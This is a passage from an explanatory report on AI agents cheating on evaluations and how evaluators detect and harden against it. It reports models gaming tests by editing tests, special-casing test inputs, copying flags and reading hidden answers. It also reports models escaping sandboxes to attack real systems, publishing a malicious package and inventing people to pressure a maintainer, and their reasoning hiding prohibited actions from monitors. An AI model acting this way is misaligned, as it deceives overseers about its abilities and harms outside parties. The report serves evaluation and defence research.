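CAISI searched the logs of evaluations it had already run for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that CAISI used language models to read the transcripts and flag possible cheating, and people then checked every reported success. At first the models flagged too much, including any internet search, so staff narrowed the rules by hand. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the models became much more reliable when they could compare each transcript with the task's intended solution.

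Two of the benchmarks were Cybench and CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. The third was SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent has to fix real bugs from open-source software so that each project's tests pass.

| Benchmark | How models passed without the intended ability | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up flags or write-ups online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
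| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these shares are very small, but they are averages over several models. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once, producing 2,490 logs. All five solutions that passed the tests without fixing the bug came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so its rate was 1 percent and the rate for the others was zero.

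The shares also include failed runs in the denominator, so they understate the effect on scores. If agents had passed a fifth of their CVE-Bench runs, 4.8 percent of all logs would equal 24 percent of the passing logs.

### Shortcuts in the mathematical core

None of the cases in CAISI's review involved a model finding a faster method for a problem the designer believed was hard. The clearest examples of that are still the passes in CryptanalysisBench that relied on faults introduced by weakening a scheme. A hardness proof for the original scheme would not have excluded those faults, because each weakened version would have needed its own proof.

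Such cases are probably rare because few hacking tasks have a core that a model needs to attack. Reviewers may also miss some of them, because an unexpectedly short calculation looks like good work, whereas an agent that searches for a flag online leaves an obvious trace. Comparing the calculation with the intended solution helps, but a different solution isn't necessarily a shortcut.

### Answers within the agent's reach

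On Cybench, only GPT-5 (three times) and o3 (once) succeeded by looking up a solution. CAISI describes these as the more recent and more capable of the models it tested. In a later account of its practices, CAISI acknowledges that its prompts had not told models they couldn't search for flags or write-ups.

Other evaluations recorded many more unintended solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) tested an agent called D-CIPHER on NYU CTF Bench, another set of hacking exercises. With web access, the agent solved 24.07 percent of the tasks, compared with 12.59 percent for the original version. Web access has legitimate uses, so cheating may not explain the whole difference, but *CTFusion* reports 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a published write-up. One source was a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark.

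In a separate comparison, D-CIPHER solved 14.44 percent of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while a no-cheat version solved 9.44 percent. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell from 12.78 percent to 10.00 percent. If the two versions were otherwise the same, roughly a third of the GPT-4.1 score and a fifth of the Gemini score depended on cheating.

Benchmarks outside security have the same problem. NIST's *Background* cites an experiment in which the evaluation company Scale AI blocked its models' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and their performance fell by about 15 percent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to answer factual questions by researching them online. Some came across the benchmark's own dataset, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for testing AI systems, and copied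 the answers.

A guarantee about the difficulty of the intended solution would not have prevented any of this. If NYU CTF Bench had instead had the simple guarantee of a new random flag for every run, the flags in the software package would have been useless, and all 63 copied flags would have failed. The 8 write-ups would still have worked because they explain a method, and some of the agents that copied flags might also have turned to write-ups.

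CAISI's agents found a Cybench answer in a configuration file. Using a new flag might not have prevented this, since it could have ended up in the same file. A designer has nothing to randomize in SWE-bench, because each task is a specific bug that already has a public fix. o3 read newer code in two tasks. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a project's history, but never at the fix it was supposed to write.

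Newer results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are much worse. *Every Model Cheats* cites an analysis called DeepSWE, in which 18 to 25 percent of the passes by Claude Opus models came from information in the project's history. Removing that history from the environment prevents this shortcut but doesn't make the bug any harder to fix.

### Effects that the verifier accepted

CVE-Bench had the highest rate of successful cheating in CAISI's review. Five models (Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o) produced the required effect on the target without using the specified flaw. In particular tasks, several models independently found the same loopholes, so these were weaknesses of the tasks more than habits of one model. CAISI's original prompt did not state that the agent must use the specified flaw. CAISI has since added that requirement to the prompt, with a warning that causing the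 effect any other way will count as a failure.

The developers of CVE-Bench found further loopholes themselves. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that they noticed one when an agent running on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept passing a relatively complex task. Agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the verifier checked only whether anything had contacted the server, and agents passed by contacting it directly. The fix affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 percent.

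A second loophole affected nine tasks, in which the verifier accepted signs of an attack in a database log even when the attack had never taken effect. The developers now require the agent to extract specific data, which lowered success rates by up to 32.5 percent. They also found two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success.

Proving that the software flaws in CVE-Bench were hard to exploit would not have prevented these passes, because the agents never exploited the flaws. Asking for data instead of an effect brings the task closer to one whose hardness can be proved. If the data are random and stored only in the target, the agent can't guess them and must get them from there. CVE-Bench now generates its secrets when a task starts because models might otherwise learn them in training. An agent may still obtain the secret through some other weakness in the target, but it would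 at least have to break in.

Coding tasks don't allow this remedy, because the result is software rather than a secret. In the five SWE-bench tasks that o4-mini passed improperly, it removed checks from the code or added special handling for cases that occurred only in the tests, which were also the verifier.

Some shortcut attempts failed because of how the evaluations were designed. Several models, most often o4-mini, edited the SWE-bench tests, but the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. On Cybench and CVE-Bench, some models weakened their own copy of a target's source code, which had no effect on the real target. These protections work regardless of the model's ability, as long as the model can't reach the machine that does the grading.

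### Attempted cheating at AISI

CAISI's shares count successful cheating, while a study AISI published in mid-2026 counts attempts. For that study, a language model read the logs of cyber evaluations and marked every action that was out of scope or against the rules. All five tested models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

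These rates count detected attempts, whether or not they worked. They include runs in which a model searches for the flag, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly, and runs in which it never solves the task. The rates therefore don't measure how many passes were false. AISI states that its staff read transcripts by hand for all of its published capability evaluations and that, "to the best of our knowledge", no model has cheated in the reported results without being caught. That assurance is only as reliable as the people and tools that read the transcripts.

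AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model, but the evidence for this is limited. With 475 runs, a measured rate of 14.1 percent is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models could easily have the same underlying rate. Five models from two companies are also too few to separate the effect of capability from that of training.

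The same NIST page describes an earlier experiment at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic with the opposite result. It used benchmark tasks altered so that no honest solution existed. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The two results may be compatible. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so skill at finding loopholes directly raises the cheating rate, whereas the models in AISI's tests could often succeed honestly.

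A configuration error removed the solution to one of AISI's own tasks, which made the task impossible. The model attempting it persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Asking the models about their conduct did not reliably detect cheating, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no more reliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of a prohibited action in 40 percent of its cheating cases.

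### How METR got three estimates for one model

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it used a set of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time.

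METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some cases, the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests or the hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR published an estimate for each way of treating the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
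|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the attempts that used the shortcut as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures could underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks as intended if the shortcut hadn't been there. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The resulting interval has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

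METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It based its view that the model was not far beyond others in software and research work on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI reviewed and approved the text before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to regard the arrangement as formal oversight.

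A hardness guarantee would have been difficult to apply here, because METR needed to know whether the model could do long software tasks, and nobody can prove a lower bound on the ability those tasks require. Denying the model access to the hidden tests and source code would have prevented the cases METR describes, and METR would not have had to choose how to score them.

### Tests that reached real systems

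Any argument that a task is hard assumes that the agent stays within the task. In 2026, four AI companies and AISI disclosed tests in which models had acted on real systems outside the task.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service for installing software.

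According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. The agents had found a way to exchange messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among these 198. This fits the warning by Abdelnabi and colleagues that when a target is harder, its surroundings become the easier route. Agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more time to look for shortcuts.

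Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that ExploitGym's published grader also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. That check would have rejected the cheated flags. But the agents did more damage because they believed it was in place, so a designer who adds such a check also needs an environment that can withstand the attacks it prompts.

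The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google occurred in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Its environments had internet access that the developers had not intended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company chose a fictional company name for one scenario without noticing that a real website used it, and some models attacked that site. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that a "misconfiguration" had let its model online, where it exploited a weakness in a third-party service. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026 and stopped when it recognized that they were real.

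These disclosures are not independent evidence of how often models leave a task, because Irregular traces the later ones to the same scenario that Anthropic described first. They are also weak evidence of hacking ability, because the real site lacked several common protections and Irregular writes that most frontier models could easily exploit it.

In four runs described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. A proof that the simulated company was hard to break into would not have applied to those attacks. If the flag was random and existed only in the simulation, breaking into the real company could not produce a pass, but the flag would not have protected that company from attack.

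Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that its models had also reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still carried out attacks unless the evidence was unambiguous. Evaluation designers can't rely on telling an agent that it has no internet access to keep it inside the task.

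AISI's case was different because it had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could install tools and work under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

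In some of these runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks this error contributed but doesn't fully explain what the agents did, because agents did similar things in runs where they had everything they needed. It is now adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Evaluators usually include a reference solution so that a failure shows something about the agent's ability, but it may also remove one reason for an agent to look for shortcuts.

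Irregular's customers wrongly believed their environment was isolated. A formal proof based on that belief would have been correct but would not have applied to the actual environment. In AISI's case, the environment was not isolated, so isolation could not have been proved.

### Why the counts are uncertain

CAISI's logs came from models released up to mid-2025, and the number of attempts per task varied. Success rates for cheating may be quite different for current models, which are better at both solving tasks as intended and cheating. Logs also contain only the shortcuts that models happened to take, and deliberate audits, such as those using the tool BenchJack, have found many more.

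Such incidents are hard to detect, even for a company searching its own records. Anthropic first examined 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. The search had missed a group of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

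Incidents are harder to find in hacking evaluations because the agents are supposed to attack things. Irregular notes that ordinary security monitors flag much of a model's legitimate activity in these tests. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic also found in testing that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

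The published rates also measure different things. CAISI counts successful cheating as a share of all logs, and AISI counts runs with at least one detected attempt. *Every Model Cheats* includes failed attempts and probing of the test infrastructure, and classifies a web search as cheating if the query names the exercise or the competition. A model that searched for a write-up and found nothing would add to the count in *Every Model Cheats* but not to CAISI's, and would add to AISI's only if searching was out of scope or against the rules.

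*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) instead examines the logs of successful runs for positive evidence of exploitation. It could confirm exploitation for only 62 to 87 percent of the flags that agents recovered. Agents may have found some of the other flags left exposed, or looked them up, remembered them or guessed them, but a lack of evidence for exploitation doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

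Logs can also reveal errors that make models look weaker than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that tasks can break as the outside world changes. More than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a benchmark for using websites, changed in some way within a year. Evaluators who search logs only for cheating, such as copying a flag, will correct scores that are too high but not scores that broken tasks have made too low.

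## Audits and controls that evaluators use in place of proof

Evaluators who rely on logs to find shortcuts learn about each one only after a model has used it. They can also search for shortcuts before a benchmark goes into use, by comparing its design with a list of known mistakes or by telling an agent to pass without doing the task. These searches find many shortcuts, but it is harder to decide how much to trust a task when a search finds nothing.

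### Checklists and empty submissions

Zhu and colleagues turned their two requirements, for valid tasks and valid grades, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. For the task, designers check, among other things, that the agent can't reach the answers, that nothing remains from earlier runs, and that an automatic reference solver passes. They also look for odd patterns in pilot runs, because agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. The checks on grades depend on the type of verifier. For example, if the verifier searches the reply for the right answer, designers check that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. A third part of the checklist covers what developers disclose about the flaws they couldn't remove.

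When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks in 2025, seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs, because it had access to the tests. Website changes after the release of OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies all three parts of the checklist to its own benchmark and names a missing human baseline as the main gap.

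*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains a second checklist, with 30 items aimed at deliberate exploitation. One item, which takes almost no effort, is to run an agent that returns only empty answers. Any task that gives this agent a score above zero has a flaw. This check would have caught the τ-bench airline tasks that rewarded doing nothing. If the verifier is deterministic, a single run is as good as a proof of whether an empty answer passes, but it shows nothing about other answers. It would not have revealed the SWE-Lancer flaw, for example, because exploiting that flaw required the agent to act.

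### Attacking a benchmark on purpose

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks by attacking them. It maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, scans the code for known types of flaw, and then writes a program meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test. Wang and colleagues made the score the target because anyone can check it, unlike a claimed flaw, which is hard to verify.

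They sorted the flaws into eight classes.

| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs input that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can sway a language model that grades it |
| Weak string matching | The verifier accepts text that only resembles a right answer |
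| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The score depends on results the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks of software, web, desktop and terminal work. BenchJack's programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The single-task flaws barely changed the scores, but one flaw in the shared design was usually enough to produce a near-perfect score. That flaw was most often poor isolation or scoring that relied on output the agent could alter. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable the benchmarks were.

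None of the ten is a set of hacking tasks, but the shortcuts CAISI found in Cybench and CVE-Bench fit the same classes. A proven lower bound on the hardness of every task would not have reduced BenchJack's scores.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks. Nearly all the original attack programs stopped working. But when BenchJack could search for new attacks, the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly vulnerable because their agents and verifiers were too closely connected for a patch to separate them. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the vulnerable share from near 100 percent to under 10 percent. It reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web navigation, though this means only that BenchJack had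 stopped finding attacks that worked.

### Hardening verifiers with a weaker model

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether today's models could prepare benchmarks for stronger ones. They first audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three models from early 2026 had to pass the tasks without solving them or seeing the verifiers' code, and a language model then judged which passes were genuine. The three models found shortcuts in 409 tasks, or 22 percent, including 47 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0.

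The audit's figures are uncertain. In June, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) had reported shortcuts in 323 of 1,968 tasks and in only 13 of the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Both studies count 3,632 shortcut runs among 4,848 passes, so the increase apparently comes from assigning runs to tasks differently, not from new attacks. The figures also depend on which model attacks. When the newer Claude Opus 5 made three attempts on each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, again without seeing the verifiers, it found a shortcut in 87 percent of them. The two sets of tasks differ, but the audit's 53 percent for Terminal-Bench 2.0 was clearly not an upper limit.

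To harden a task, Zeng and colleagues first move the verifier into its own environment and copy in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. An attacking model, which can read the verifier's code, then tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a repairing model changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files. The change takes effect only if a review finds that the task is still the same, stored honest solutions still pass, and a fresh model can still solve the task unaided. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.

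GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, which did this work, are weaker than the three models that later attacked the hardened tasks. The table shows the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded before and after hardening. Opus 5 was usually the most successful of the three.

| Benchmark | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
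| SETA, automatically generated terminal tasks (155) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
| KernelBench, writing fast programs for graphics chips (53) | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |

Weaker models can make tasks more resistant to attacks by stronger ones, but much of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from isolating the verifier, before any search for flaws. Isolation cut the success rate of attacks based on published tricks from 95.4 to 18.3 percent, and the repair cycle then cut it to 5.2 percent.

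The attacks that used the verifier's code did much better. Cryptographers would pay most attention to these, because they expect a scheme to remain secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Hardened benchmarks mostly don't meet that standard, unlike hash puzzles, where reading the verifier doesn't help a solver. If a benchmark's developers publish its verifier, later models may also be trained on it.

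Repairs can also make a verifier so strict that it rejects honest solutions. In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the loop checked each repair against only one reference solution. The final verifier blocked every test attack, but it also blocked every honest solution until a further repair relaxed it. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task requires securely overwriting a file, and from inside the test environment the result is indistinguishable from ordinary deletion.

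### Planted loopholes

Another approach is to plant a loophole and record which agents use it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, define a hack-verifiable environment as one that contains shortcuts chosen by the designer and automatically detects when an agent uses one. They add a small file system to 21 text-based games. Depending on the game, the file system contains the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or files that reveal or alter the opponent's instructions.

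The hack rate is the share of trajectories in which the model uses at least one planted loophole, where a trajectory is a series of up to ten games that the model remembers. The hack-free win rate is the share of games won among those in which the model used no loophole. This win rate may overstate ability because models used loopholes more often when games were harder, so the remaining games may be easier than average. Leaving out the cheating attempts METR found was risky for much the same reason.

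Across 12 models, the average hack rate ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behavior with one loophole poorly predicted its behavior with another. For example, GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution but exploited the planted bugs in 40 percent of trajectories.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied the method to 89 terminal tasks. It put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder the agent could open, and logged every access. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, similar to the one in Terminal-Bench 3, reduced this to 15.9 percent, and naming the folder as forbidden reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 to 59.8 percent with the general instruction, and was 16.3 percent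 when the prompt named the folder.

Roth and colleagues call the method "sound but not complete". Every recorded access happened, but an agent that gets around the verifier another way counts as honest, so the rates are a lower bound on cheating. A recorded access also doesn't by itself show that the agent was dishonest. A note in the folder describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them, and in one run Opus 5 openly reported having read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

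Evaluators can't reliably estimate how often agents use unplanted loopholes from how often they use planted ones. If agents use a planted loophole in 16 percent of runs, that rate wouldDApply to the others only if they were as easy to find and as attractive as a folder containing the answers, and nobody can check that without knowing what they are. Cheating rates also varied widely between tests when Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of cheating. All four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks in one test, and on at most 2 percent in the other. GLM-5.2 used the planted folders most often of the four but cheated least on the impossible tasks. A planted loophole may even hide the others, since an agent that has found an easy answer has no reason to look for a harder way around the verifier.

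### Reading the transcripts

Reviewing transcripts can reveal shortcuts that no designer anticipated, if a model used them and a reviewer notices. Since its first review, CAISI has combined the scores of several AI reviewers, because a single one occasionally misses a case or raises a false alarm. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks released in November, follows a similar procedure. During construction, its developers ran trials in which they told agents to attack the tasks. Language models then read every trial in the audited results, and people checked each reported exploit against the agent's commands. An attempt counts only if the commands show its purpose, since models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they write down.

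Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passes on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that the compared models had all passed, the share with confirmed cheating rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, but was 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the decline to better alignment, because the runs may have differed in what the agents could access.

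People don't always agree on what counts as an earned pass. Two of the researchers separately labeled 39 passes and agreed on 34. Most passes were obviously fine, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

Luo and colleagues also examined what happens after a repair. They use "route closure" to mean that the recorded exploit no longer works, and "empirical channel closure" to mean that no fresh attempt reaches the protected information by any route. In one task, a patch closed the recorded route, and replaying the old exploit failed. But the environment contained a second copy of the hidden test, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed that copy, no attempt in another small run reached the hidden test. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if agents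 had a one in seven chance of finding a remaining leak on each attempt, eight attempts would all miss it about 29 percent of the time.

### Found shortcuts and failed searches

Finding a shortcut proves an upper limit on the cost of passing a task. If an agent passes for two dollars without the intended ability, the cheapest way to pass costs at most two dollars, and that limit holds unless someone changes the task. A failed search makes it less likely that a shortcut exists, by an amount that depends on the searcher's skill, but it does not establish a minimum cost.

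Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a task has a shortcut, and a search finds none. If the searcher would find an existing shortcut 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If the searcher would find it only 30 percent of the time, the chance is still about 41 percent. The evaluator rarely knows the searcher's success rate, because measuring it would require a set of tasks whose shortcuts are all known.

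The hardened KernelBench tasks show that repeated attacks can fail even when shortcuts exist. Without the verifier's code, Opus 5 found no shortcut in 159 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would exclude a success rate above about 2 percent for that kind of attack, with 95 percent confidence. With the code, the same model found a shortcut in 47 of the 53 tasks. More attempts without the code might still have missed these shortcuts.

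Zhong and colleagues reasonably argue that an evaluator doesn't need to know that no shortcut exists, only that the model under test won't find one. An attacker from the same generation as the tested model probably thinks of similar tricks, so it is unlikely to miss a shortcut that the tested model would find. A model in an ordinary evaluation also isn't told to cheat, so it should find fewer shortcuts than a dedicated attacker. The argument is weakest when a new model is more capable than any available attacker, which is often the case in dangerous-capability evaluations. Luo and colleagues found that newer models often cheated on tasks that older ones had passed honestly. Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, there were 70 on which only GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and 1 on which only GPT-5.1 did.

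### How far the likeness with cryptography holds

Hardness assumptions also rest on failed attacks, in some cases over decades. They too depend on who or what did the searching, as Anthropic's attack on the small version of HAWK showed.

However, far more searching went into HAWK than into each benchmark task. The Hacker News reports that NIST admitted nine signature schemes to the round that included HAWK, so expert reviewers could concentrate on those. Zeng and colleagues spent an average of $1.45 per task on hardening Terminal-Bench, which covered at most 45 attacks by a single model. At that rate, the $100,000 that went into the HAWK attack would cover about 69,000 tasks. With a larger budget, they would probably have found more shortcuts, since the success rate of attacks with access to the verifier's code was still falling in the final rounds, from 67.0 percent after ten rounds to 63.1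 percent after fifteen.

Reductions also let cryptographers concentrate their efforts. If a hundred schemes depend on one lattice problem, every failed attack on that problem is evidence that all of them are secure. Benchmark tasks usually have separate verifiers, so a failed attack on one task is evidence about the others only where the verifiers share code. KernelBench is a favorable case because its tasks share a grading program. Zhong and colleagues found that the final defenses for one task all came from work on 13 others.

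Cryptographers can also leave a safety margin, because they know roughly how much computation the best attack takes. If attacks become a thousand times faster, ten more bits in a hash puzzle restore the original difficulty. Evaluators can't adjust a verifier this way. The cost of using a shortcut is unknown until someone finds it, and is then usually a few dollars. Repairing a verifier also changes what is being attacked, so each new version starts with a shorter record of failed attacks than the one before.

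Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, sees the scheme's withdrawal as evidence that NIST's review process works, since the weakness was found while HAWK was still a candidate. Wetmore writes for a security company that sells related products, but the point is fair. With benchmarks, the order is often reversed, and developers publish scores before auditors find the flaws.

Cryptographic software may be a closer comparison. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein writes on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that security failures often come from software problems that aren't visible in a scheme's specification. A verifier is also software, and it usually has far fewer reviewers than a cryptographic library. In CryptanalysisBench, most of the full-strength breaks came from programming bugs, even though the schemes' designers were experts who knew that others would attack their work.

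## From a task result to a claim about ability

If an evaluator has removed every shortcut from a set of tasks, a pass shows that the model could do that task on that occasion. But decisions about releasing a model depend on broader claims, such as that it can or can't break into company networks. Two theoretical papers from 2026 establish how far a finite number of tests can support such claims.

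### What a finite number of passes can certify

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability as a property of a model's behavior over a whole family of tasks. The evaluator tries only some of these tasks, and what the evaluator can certify depends on whether the claim concerns average performance or every task.

A model's average accuracy on a task is easy to estimate from a random sample of problems. For example, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to pose the addition of two 20-bit numbers, which are whole numbers up to about a million. If an evaluator draws 5,000 of these problems at random, the model's share of correct answers will be within 2 percentage points of its accuracy on all 1.1 trillion at least 95 percent of the time. This holds no matter how the model gets its answers.

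An evaluator needs more tests when a claim covers several settings, which Wu and colleagues call environments. If a hundred environments have nothing in common, the evaluator needs about a hundred times as many tests as for one. If they overlap, a single sample can serve for all of them. Suppose each environment draws evenly from a different half of the same pool of tasks. The evaluator can sample from the whole pool and, for each environment, give a result a weight of 2 if the task belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The number of tests then has to grow only in proportion to (1 + V) × log m / ε², where m is the number of environments and ε is the permitted error. V is the variance of the weights in the environment where it is highest, using the pool that makes this maximum as small as possible. It is larger when the environments overlap less. In this example the weights have a variance of 1,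 so V is at most 1.

These guarantees assume that the evaluator knows the family of tasks and can sample from it. But nobody has a list of the networks that attackers will target, so evaluators build a few examples and must judge how far the results extend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but could not say from this result whether it could attack well-defended ones.

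### Claims about every case

Random sampling can't certify that a model is always right. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how many of 2⁴⁰ possible additions a model gets wrong, to within 1,000. One model might make no errors, while another is wrong on 2,001 consecutive inputs, a flaw that takes only two simple comparisons to program. A random sample of 137 million inputs will miss all of those errors at least three-quarters of the time. When it does, both models give identical answers on the sample, so any count the evaluator reports will be off by more than 1,000 for one of them.

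Wu and colleagues prove the general version for functions that small circuits can compute. For n-bit inputs, no evaluator can reliably estimate the count to within M when the number of tests times 2M + 1 is at most 2ⁿ⁻². The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only the model's answers and must allow for every small circuit. Knowing more about the model can remove this limit. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model checks whether some fixed set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. If the model uses the wrong set, it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error.

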